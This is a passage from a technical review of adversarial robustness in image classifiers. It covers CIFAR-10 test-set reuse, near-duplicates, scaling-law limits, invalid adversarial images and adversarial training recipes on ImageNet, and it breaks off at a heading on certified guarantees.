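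A slope above 1 means that newer, more accurate networks lose fewer points, but this is partly because a network with 98% accuracy has few points to lose. Recht and colleagues found a better fit on a scale that converts each accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale PyramidNet, the best classifier in the table, falls from 2.144 to 1.695, a loss of 0.449. The random features, the worst, fall from 1.063 to 0.616, a loss of 0.447. The losses are nearly equal, as one would expect if the new images were simply harder for all the classifiers, which leaves little room for overfitting that grew with each generation of networks.

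It does not rule out overfitting that inflated every network's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Such overfitting would not affect comparisons between methods.

Slight differences in how people choose the images can easily account for the drops. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labelled versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how readily online workers had matched the pictures to their classes. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions. On the easiest one, the networks did about two points better than on the original images.

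Recht and colleagues thought CIFAR-10 would probably show more adaptive overfitting than ImageNet, because experiments on it take little compute and many people have tuned networks on it. They found no sign of this. One possible reason is that researchers mostly adopt a new design only when it is clearly better, which limits how much they can learn about the test images. Another is that the networks people actually train are too similar to overfit in very different ways.

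### Near-duplicates

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 have already seen near-copies of some test images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, used it to find the most similar training image for each test image, and checked the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a near-copy in the training set, such as the same photograph with shifted colours or a different crop, and 39 with a near-copy elsewhere in the test set. Together they make up 3.25% of the test set. Recht and colleagues had put the share of test images duplicated in the training set at 8%, so the count depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates.

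A 110-layer ResNet made no mistakes on the test images that have near-copies in the training set, while its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. Barz and Denzler replaced those test images with new ones from the same source and retrained six networks. Error rates rose by 0.41 points on average, and only two networks, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places in the ranking.

Barz and Denzler did not attack their networks, so the effect on robust accuracy is unknown, but it has an upper limit. If a network withstood attacks on half of the ordinary test images and on all 286 with copies in the training set, its robust accuracy would be 0.0286 × 50 ≈ 1.4 points too high. The copies could only create a difference that large between two methods if one memorised the copied images and the other gained nothing from them. Many papers report gains of this size, so a test on the cleaned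 set would be an easy precaution.

### Robust accuracy on new images

The findings on clean accuracy may not hold for robust accuracy. Recht and colleagues tested only one adversarially trained network, a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, and measured only its clean accuracy, which fell almost exactly on the line. Robust accuracy leaves more room for lucky choices, because it can swing by several points between epochs and many researchers have used the test images to pick the best epoch.

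Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, provide the most direct evidence. They attacked 706 robust networks, 396 of them trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, on images that differ from the training data. For CIFAR-10 these included:

- the new test set by Recht and colleagues, and a second one that another group drew from the same source
- ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to 32×32 pixels
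- artistic renderings, such as drawings, of eight of the classes
- the original test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each

Running AutoAttack on 80 sets of images per network would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used a faster attack. Its results on the ordinary test sets differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell by 18 points on average. The table shows some of the networks, with the natural changes and the corruptions each making up half of the last column:

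| Network | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring network, from 2023 | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| DKL, 28 layers | 67.7% | 42.4% |
| DDPM, 70 layers | 66.2% | 42.7% |
| HAT, 28 layers | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| AWP, 28 layers | 60.1% | 38.2% |
| TRADES, 34 layers | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Wong's one-step method, 18 layers | 43.3% | 25.3% |

Models keep broadly the same ranking when the test images change. For most kinds of change, a linear fit to the scores on the original images explained more than 90% of the variation in the scores on the changed ones. Li and colleagues name artistic renderings, noise, fog and contrast changes as the exceptions for CIFAR-10, but not the newly collected test sets. This pattern would be very unlikely if most of the progress had been specific to the original images.

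Small leads are less likely to hold when the images change. DKL leads DDPM by 1.5 points on the original images but trails it by 0.3 on the changed ones. HAT's 0.8-point lead over AWP becomes a 3.1-point deficit, largely because HAT is very sensitive to noise. Gaussian noise lowered its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of 9. Where the straight line fitted poorly, the outliers were mostly strong networks, the ones researchers most want to compare.

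The new test sets are also too small to reliably rank models with similar robust accuracy. With 2,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a real two-point lead could disappear by chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the original images brings diminishing returns elsewhere, because the strongest networks lose the most points on the changed images. But the highest-scoring network in the table kept a larger share of its robust accuracy on those images than Wong's network did, 63% compared with 58%. Judging by these two networks, each point gained on the original images came with about 0.7 points on the changed ones. Extending their fitted line, Li and colleagues predict that a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original test set would reach only 66% on the changed images. No network in the study scored above 71% on the original set,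 so this prediction assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data.

Li and colleagues also kept the original images and changed the attack. Robust accuracy at 8/255, the leaderboard score, predicted robustness well at a larger ℓ∞ radius, under an ℓ2 attack and against recolouring. It was almost unrelated to robustness against an attack that warps the image, or against one that limits how different the image may look, as measured by another neural network. One network, trained with a method called hypersphere embedding, ranked 70th on the standard test and third when the unfamiliar attacks were also included.

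Testing on new images cannot show whether researchers have overfitted to the attack. AutoAttack is as fixed as the test set, so someone who tries many defences against it may end up with one that AutoAttack is unusually bad at breaking. Croce and colleagues foresaw this and invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for individual networks on the leaderboard. Li's faster attack is too similar to AutoAttack to serve as an independent check.

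### The largest training runs

Reuse of the test set does not explain why the best scores are still so far below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers had used too little computation. The group, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from three generators run at several quality settings, and the networks saw almost every image only once.

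The recipe combined several techniques that earlier work had found useful: the TRADES loss with ten-step PGD, weight averaging and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. The learning rate followed a cyclic schedule with a cosine decline, for which Bartoldson and colleagues cite Smith and Topin. The schedule therefore has the same origin as the one in DAWNBench, but the runs were much longer. The group's largest run processed 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10, whereas Wong's one-step training took 30 epochs. Each update also needed about nine times as much computation as one in ordinary training.

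That largest run produced a network with 366 million parameters, 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71.07%. The network trained on 300 million different generated images, some of them twice, mixed with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Robust overfitting is much less of a danger when most images are new.

A smaller run by Bartoldson and colleagues is more informative about method comparisons. An earlier record-holding network, by Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%. They gained 0.9 points by better balancing network size and data, without a new defence.

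### The formula and its plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that predicts the loss on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + F)^ε

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. F is the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, with 0 meaning no difference. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16.

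The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second is the loss from having too few images. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, though slowly. Doubling the size of the network reduces the first term by only 15%. The third term is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and it is higher when the generated images are worse. A second fit converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

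accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Putting numbers into the two formulas gives:

| Case | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record run, best available generator (F = 1.65) | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% |
| Unlimited size and data, same generator | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| 10³⁰ operations, perfect generator (F = 0) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.480 | 88.7% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect generator | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

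The last row shows the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. Both figures assume an unlimited supply of perfect images. With the best generator they had, the formula levels off at about 84%.

The formula's prediction for the record run was only about a point too low, even though that run used about six times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the formula. But 10³⁰ operations is 700 million times what the record run used. According to the formula, the best use of that much computation would be a network with nearly three trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images.

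The plateau itself is also open to doubt. The formula contains a floor because Bartoldson and colleagues chose one that does, following earlier work on language models. They also fitted a simpler curve with no floor. For one of the better generators and a budget of 10²⁵ operations, that curve predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), while the formula above predicts 0.61 (about 80%) and a third, more complicated one predicts 0.63 (about 79%). Bartoldson and colleagues present the three approaches as agreeing. The approaches do roughly agree on how to divide computation between network size and data, but their predictions of the resulting robustness differ by up to ten points.

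The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. A straight line fits the trained networks well, but it would give an accuracy above 100% at losses below 0.34, so the true relationship must curve somewhere. Nobody knows whether it is still straight at a loss of 0.48. The third formula puts the loss floor at 0.52, which alone would lower the accuracy plateau to about 87%.

The more modest conclusion, that more computation helps very little near the record, is much safer. By the formula, training a network twice as large on twice as many images would take four times the computation and add about 1.5 points.

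### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the plateau was real and arose because some attacks change what a picture appears to show. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, the benchmark counts "dog" as wrong, even though a person would give the same answer. The researchers call such pictures invalid. The usual radius of 8/255 was meant to be small enough to prevent them.

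AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images at their own pace and marked each answer as confident or not. GPT-4 did the same. The three people then classified the originals.

On average, the people classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 altered images correctly, or 64%. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the formula. GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

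Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants got it right, or if one did so confidently. This left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

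The study is convincing evidence that invalid images exist at this radius. All three people did at least 21 points worse on the altered images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found that small changes to ImageNet photographs can fool people, and do so more often when the changes are designed to fool a robust network. This makes sense, because an attacker can fool a fragile network with faint patterns that people ignore, but has to alter more meaningful features to fool a robust one.

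The size of the effect is much less certain, partly because only three people classified the images, and all three worked on the project. Their average accuracy was 25 points lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, so they must have misclassified about 11% of these images before any attack, as many CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise. The attack therefore accounts for 25% of 2,629 images, or 6.6% of the test set, rather than the whole 9.5% error.

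The figure of 90.46% for people is also not comparable to a network's robust accuracy, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the network, and people then looked at the results. An attack designed to fool people might cause more errors, including on the 7,371 images that the study assumes people get right. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not show how people would perform under such an attack. The human estimate and the plateau could each be wrong by several points, so their close agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

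Removing the 727 images from the benchmark may also overstate the network's robustness, since the network is supposed to withstand every allowed change. For each image, AutoAttack found one change that fools both the network and people, but a different or smaller change might fool the network and leave the object easy to recognise. To justify removing an image, one would have to search for such a change and fail to find it.

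Invalid images matter most at the top of the leaderboard. A method that raises robust accuracy from 50% to 52% is still far from any plausible ceiling, so a few hundred invalid images are unlikely to explain its gain. For a network at 74%, they may make up more than a quarter of the remaining errors, and a network that stopped making those errors would have learned to give answers people would call wrong. Training may already encourage this somewhat. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse, altered by a ten-step training attack, that could pass for a dog, although the network is trained to call it a horse.

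### The current record

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still listed the network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with an AutoAttack score of 73.71%. A month later, *VanillaBench* listed a network with a score of 75.28%. Both can be right, because RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. The network with the higher AutoAttack score may do worse under a stronger attack, so the network by Bartoldson and colleagues may still be the most robust under the best attacks known.

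Wang also reports an improvement on it. He replaced the network's last layer, which computes weighted sums, with one that compares each image's features with a typical example of every class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's because Wang, who had a single GPU, used a quarter of the test images, fewer attack steps and three of AutoAttack's four attacks.

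The new layer's typical examples depend partly on the network's initial predictions for the other images in the same batch. A tiny change to one image can therefore shift these examples abruptly, which hinders gradient attacks. Wang recognised the problem and added attacks on smoother stand-ins for the network. However, other researchers' adaptive attacks have often broken defences of this kind, and the gain of 2.3 points corresponds to fewer than 60 of the 2,500 images he tested.

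## Adversarial training on ImageNet and larger image collections

CIFAR-10 networks keep roughly the same ranking when researchers test them on new 32×32 images. Moving to ImageNet is a bigger change because it has larger images, more classes and far more training data. Researchers who applied adversarial training to ImageNet found that more data and larger networks still helped, but that advice from CIFAR-10 about augmentation, architecture and training length often did not apply.

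### What a radius means on a larger picture

A 224×224 colour picture consists of 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ2 change of length 1, spread evenly, moves each value by

255 / √3,072 ≈ 4.6 brightness levels on CIFAR-10

255 / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 of a level on ImageNet

To allow the same average change per value, the ℓ2 radius on ImageNet must be 7 times the CIFAR-10 radius, the same as the ratio of the pictures' widths. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 would become 3.5. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested their networks at a radius of 2, which allows an average change of about 1.3 levels per value.

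The same ℓ∞ radius gives an attacker more power on a larger image, even though it allows the same change to each value. Suppose someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 image by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block. The attacker can still make any change that was possible on the small image by repeating it across each block, but can also change the 49 copies separately. The earlier argument about coordinated shifts suggests how large this effect could be. If a unit's weights are equal in size and have a total Euclidean length of 1, the worst change moves its sum by ε√n, where n is the number of input values. At ε = 8/255, that is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224×224 ImageNet image.

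Larger pictures also show the network more detail, which helps the defender. To see which effect is stronger, Singh and colleagues took a large convolutional network trained on 224×224 pictures and tested it at other sizes. The table gives its accuracy under AutoAttack:

| ℓ∞ radius | 192 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
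| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At the two smaller radii, the extra detail helped the model more than the extra freedom helped the attacker at every image size above 224 pixels. At 8/255, the attacker benefited more at 288 pixels and above.

Most ImageNet work uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, which *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls the most common setup. This value, half the CIFAR-10 radius, is a convention and was not calculated. Singh and colleagues think larger changes might still be imperceptible, so human eyesight does not require a radius this small. The most likely reason for it is that ImageNet is difficult. Its 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a small change is often enough to make a network choose the wrong class. When Singh and colleagues retrained their best network for 8/255, it kept 33.2% accuracy at that radius,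 well above the previous best of 28.7%.

Scores of 57% on ImageNet at 4/255 and 57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from quite different tests. Readers can compare how the methods rank on the two datasets, but not the scores.

### The first ImageNet experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used 50 machines to train Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. At a radius of 4/255, this raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.0%, but under a multi-step attack only from 5.5% to 7.5%. Training on multi-step examples took far more computation and brought no benefit.

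Some findings from small datasets had already failed to hold on ImageNet. Adversarial training had improved clean accuracy on small datasets, but it lowered it by 0.8 points on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which would help a network that overfits a small dataset but hurt one that struggles to fit a large one. Another group had replaced every image in the batch with an adversarial example on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without losing clean accuracy, but replacing half of them worked better on ImageNet.

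Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained against multi-step attacks and came to the opposite view about mixed batches, because removing the clean images raised robust accuracy by 18 points. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which blends the different statistics of clean and attacked images. Robustness also kept improving as they deepened the network, up to 638 layers. Their attacker had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, which is easier to defend against than an attacker that can aim for any wrong class.

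A year later, Wong and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet network in 12 hours. By then researchers could train a few such networks, but searching over many training recipes still took a lot of compute.

### A recipe tuned on a tenth of the classes

Tuning a training recipe on part of ImageNet saves computation. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) tuned theirs on 100 randomly chosen classes. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses attention to exchange information between patches. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it normally needs heavy augmentation. This includes MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures, CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, and random changes of colour and shape.

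Debenedetti and colleagues started with XCiT-S12, a transformer that beats a ResNet-50 by six points in ordinary training. When they used its ordinary recipe for adversarial training, it reached only 28.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for the ResNet-50. They then trained 32 networks on the 100 classes to find better settings. Three changes helped, and they tested each of them again on the full dataset:

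| Change | Gain with 100 classes | Gain with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the attack radius gradually at the start | 4.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Light augmentation instead of heavy | 3.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Ten times the weight decay | about 3 points | 3.0 points |

All three changes helped at both scales, but the gradual start helped the most with 100 classes and very little with 1,000. The 100-class experiments also used a much smaller network and a weaker test, which may explain some of this difference. Whether to blank out random rectangles in the training pictures made no difference with 100 classes but made a 1.2-point difference with 1,000.

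The weight-decay result agrees with Pang and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10. The augmentation result conflicts with earlier findings on small images, where heavy augmentation had made convolutional networks more robust. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacked images are already so hard to learn that heavy augmentation uses up capacity the network needs.

They also tried both recipes on three other networks. DeiT-S is an early transformer, PoolFormer-M12 replaces attention with simple averaging, and ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network that borrows some ideas from transformers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

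| Network | Ordinary recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% | 44.44% |

Changing the recipe reverses the order of the four networks, so comparing them under the ordinary recipe would have led someone to choose the one that does worst under the other. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.08% because its training collapsed, and PoolFormer-M12 kept its old weight decay because the higher value made training unstable. Without adversarial training, all four networks had higher clean accuracy with the heavy recipe, so clean accuracy would have been a poor way to choose a recipe for robustness, as it was for weight decay on CIFAR-10.

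To explain the improvement, Debenedetti and colleagues measured how close a one-step training attack came to a strong attack. If the one-step attack raises the loss to 1.8 and a 200-step attack raises it to 2.0, the shortfall is 10%. With the light recipe, the shortfall was small throughout training. With the heavy recipe, the one-step attack was very ineffective, so the network seldom trained on examples close to the worst case.

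However, one-step training had a weakness at larger model sizes. XCiT-L12, with 104 million parameters, scored 43.78% when trained with one-step attacks, below the 45.24% of a version half its size. The larger network did better than the smaller one against ten-step PGD, so testing with that attack alone would have hidden the problem. Training with two attack steps raised the larger network's score from 43.78% to 47.60%.

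### Starting from an ordinary network

A year later, Singh and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about heavy augmentation. They initialised adversarial training with a network that had already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures, instead of with random weights. They also replaced the "stem", the part of the network that first cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. The table adds one change at a time and gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

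| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

ViT-S is a small version of the standard vision transformer. Singh and colleagues also failed to train ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. With the better starting point, heavy augmentation added about five points. The two papers therefore agree on the experiment they both ran, and the advice to use light augmentation applies only to networks that start from random weights.

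Heavy augmentation made almost no difference to the transformers within 50 epochs. The final step improved them by four to five points, but the table has no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so some or all of that gain may come from the longer training alone.

The gain from longer training contradicts a result from smaller datasets. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) studied recipes mainly on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and Singh and colleagues cite its claim that longer training does not improve robustness. On ImageNet, all six networks they trained for 300 epochs improved, by 2.0 to 5.7 points. The earlier paper did include an ImageNet test, in which its recipe raised the transformer ViT-B from 28.81% to 34.62%, but those runs lasted only ten epochs to save time, so they did not test the effect of longer training.

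These results also make robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 a less reliable guide to training on larger datasets. Rice and colleagues had seen robustness decline late in training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but Singh's networks were still better after 300 epochs than after 50. Heavy augmentation may have delayed the overfitting, because with it the network rarely sees the same picture twice.

Pre-training helped here, as it had on CIFAR-10, but starting from a network trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection about ten times as large, gave no further benefit. Extra attack steps made little difference. With ConvNeXt-T and the new stem, two-step training was 1.1 points better than one-step training after 50 epochs, and a third step added 0.7 points to the 300-epoch result. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and differences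 this small could be partly due to chance.

The new stem helped most against attacks that the networks had not been trained on. It added only half a point to ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ score (first row of the table), but raised its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2%.

### Training on a billion pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues had to generate extra images for CIFAR-10 because its training set is so small, but billions of ordinary photographs are available on the web. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used two collections of these, LAION-400M, with about 400 million images, and DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion.

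Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues used the text encoder from CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and a picture and its caption get similar lists. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder. The attack changes a picture so that its numbers match the caption's less closely, and training teaches the image encoder to match them anyway.

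AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on large image collections, reduces computation by training in two stages. The long first stage uses pictures shrunk to 112×112 pixels or less and, in most runs, a one-step attack. The short second stage uses full-sized pictures and a three-step attack. In a trial on ImageNet, shrinking the pictures cut computation by three-quarters and robust accuracy by only two points, from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%. In the first stage, one attack step worked as well as three.

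Both shortcuts resemble the progressive resizing and one-step attacks of earlier fast training. They worked here at a much larger scale, as long as they were followed by training with a stronger attack on full-sized images.

The next table shows how robustness grew. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size, and the scores are for twenty-step PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Extra training data | Pictures processed in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
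|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

The number of images processed includes repeats. The largest network was no better than the mid-sized one when both trained on ImageNet alone, but it was 2.2 points better when both also trained on ImageNet-21K. This matches the CIFAR-10 finding that network size and data have to grow together.

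Wang and colleagues conclude that richer and more diverse data are central to the gains, but their one controlled comparison supports this only weakly. Adding ImageNet-21K without training for longer improved ViT-L by 1.1 points, and tripling the length of training on the larger collection added another 2.2. They also report diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet alone, so extra data may help mostly by making long training worthwhile.

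Their largest network, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters. It scored 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. The 11.4-point improvement took about sixteen times as much computation. Near the CIFAR-10 record, the formula by Bartoldson and colleagues predicts only about 1.5 points for each fourfold increase in computation, so robust training on ImageNet was probably further from its limits. ViT-g was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also improved on the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

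Wang and colleagues also compared a transformer with ConvNeXt at two scales:

| Scale | Transformer | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, ImageNet only | 53.0% | 54.2% | 1.2 points |
| Large size, with LAION-400M | 62.2% | 58.5% | −3.7 points |

This is direct evidence against assuming that a ranking holds for larger data and models. A researcher relying on the small experiment would have chosen ConvNeXt, but the transformer did better in the large one. The comparison may not be entirely fair to ConvNeXt, because Wang and colleagues chose the recipe through experiments on ViT-B. A third design, Swin, could not train properly on the shrunken pictures.

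*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found a similar benefit from scale in 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness improved with the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. The study supports the general trend, but its attacks were changes such as random noise, masks and altered style, not small worst-case changes.

### Generated pictures and recent results

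Generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by many points, but early attempts to use them on ImageNet brought little improvement, according to Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. The benefit carried over once they scaled up both the generated data and the networks and found ways to control oscillations in the training loss, which led to overfitting. They reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, about half a point above ViT-g, but this lead is smaller than the standard error of a score on 5,000 images.

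Some of the benefit of synthetic training data on small images may be specific to the test set. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that synthetic data helped most on the test images most similar to it. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. Web collections could have a related problem. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so a crawl of a billion pictures may include copies of some test images.

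AdvXL's two best networks were apparently missing from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, in July 2026. Both have a clean accuracy of 83.9%, but the figures in *VanillaBench* imply that no ImageNet network on the leaderboard exceeded 81.48%. Researchers still use AdvXL networks: *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests them as image encoders in a language model.

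### Robust ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10

Researchers can also take a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it briefly on a smaller dataset. Debenedetti and colleagues compared this with training XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 from the beginning:

| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 82.84% | 39.49% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 80.01% | 47.88% |
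| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 90.06% | 56.14% |

Trained only on CIFAR-10, the transformer was less robust than the 18-layer ResNet that Wong and colleagues had trained in minutes (43.21% on RobustBench). On ImageNet, the same transformer beat a ResNet-50 by more than six points. A researcher using only CIFAR-10 would have had good reason to reject a design that does better on ImageNet. The transformer did poorly on CIFAR-10 mostly because it had too little data, since pre-training on ImageNet added nearly 17 points.

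The RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 still shows this bias toward convolutional networks. The highest-ranked transformer, XCiT-L12, is number 44, and all the networks above it are convolutional or mostly so. Many of those networks were also trained on millions of generated images, so the ranking reflects training data as well as architecture.

Robustness does not transfer unless the fine-tuning is also adversarial. On Oxford Flowers, a dataset of flower photographs, a robust XCiT-S12 reached 47.91% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial fine-tuning, but only 5.71% after standard fine-tuning.

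An advantage on ImageNet can also be much smaller after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The light recipe beat the ordinary one by 13.1 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Debenedetti and colleagues then pre-trained XCiT-S12 with each recipe at 8/255 and fine-tuned both versions the same way. The light recipe led by 5.5 points on Oxford Flowers but only 1.8 on CIFAR-10.

For a rough comparison of rankings, five ImageNet networks have published scores at 8/255 on ImageNet and, after fine-tuning, on both CIFAR datasets. The figures come from Singh and colleagues and Debenedetti and colleagues:

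| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, new stem | 33.2% | 34.24% | 58.17% |
| ConvNeXt-T, new stem | 29.6% | 32.30% | 55.97% |
| XCiT-L12 | 28.7% | 35.08% | 57.58% |
| XCiT-S12 | 25.0% | 32.19% | 56.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.7% | 22.01% | 41.56% |

Eight of the ten pairs of networks rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the other two, the gap is less than a point on one of the datasets. This is fairly good agreement, but five networks are very few, and each was pretrained on ImageNet before its CIFAR-10 training, which should make the rankings more alike.

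The sizes of the gaps agree much less well. ConvNeXt-T leads XCiT-S12 by 4.6 points on ImageNet but trails it by 0.2 on CIFAR-10. On Oxford Flowers, whose images are 224×224, it leads by 3.0 points. Flowers has far fewer training images than CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10's small images are a more likely reason for the lost lead than its amount of data. Singh and colleagues also expected better fine-tuning settings to improve their CIFAR results.

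More classes can change a ranking even when the images stay the same size. Entries 20 to 24 on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard are within 0.6 points of each other. On CIFAR-10, networks of the same sizes trained with the same five methods range from 56.26% to 61.04%. The two methods that used generated images lead the other three by an average of nearly four points on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Neighbouring entries are bound to have similar CIFAR-100 scores, so this comparison is weak evidence about methods in general, but it does show that a lead of several points on CIFAR-10 can almost disappear on a dataset with the same number of images of the same size.

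## Certified guarantees on ImageNet

The ImageNet scores in the previous section were measured with attacks, so they are not certified guarantees. The main certification methods differ greatly in how well they scale. Randomized smoothing only requires running a classifier many times, so it worked on ImageNet from the start. Lipschitz-bounded networks took years longer to reach ImageNet, and interval-based methods have so far worked only on downscaled ImageNet images.

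### From a vote to a radius

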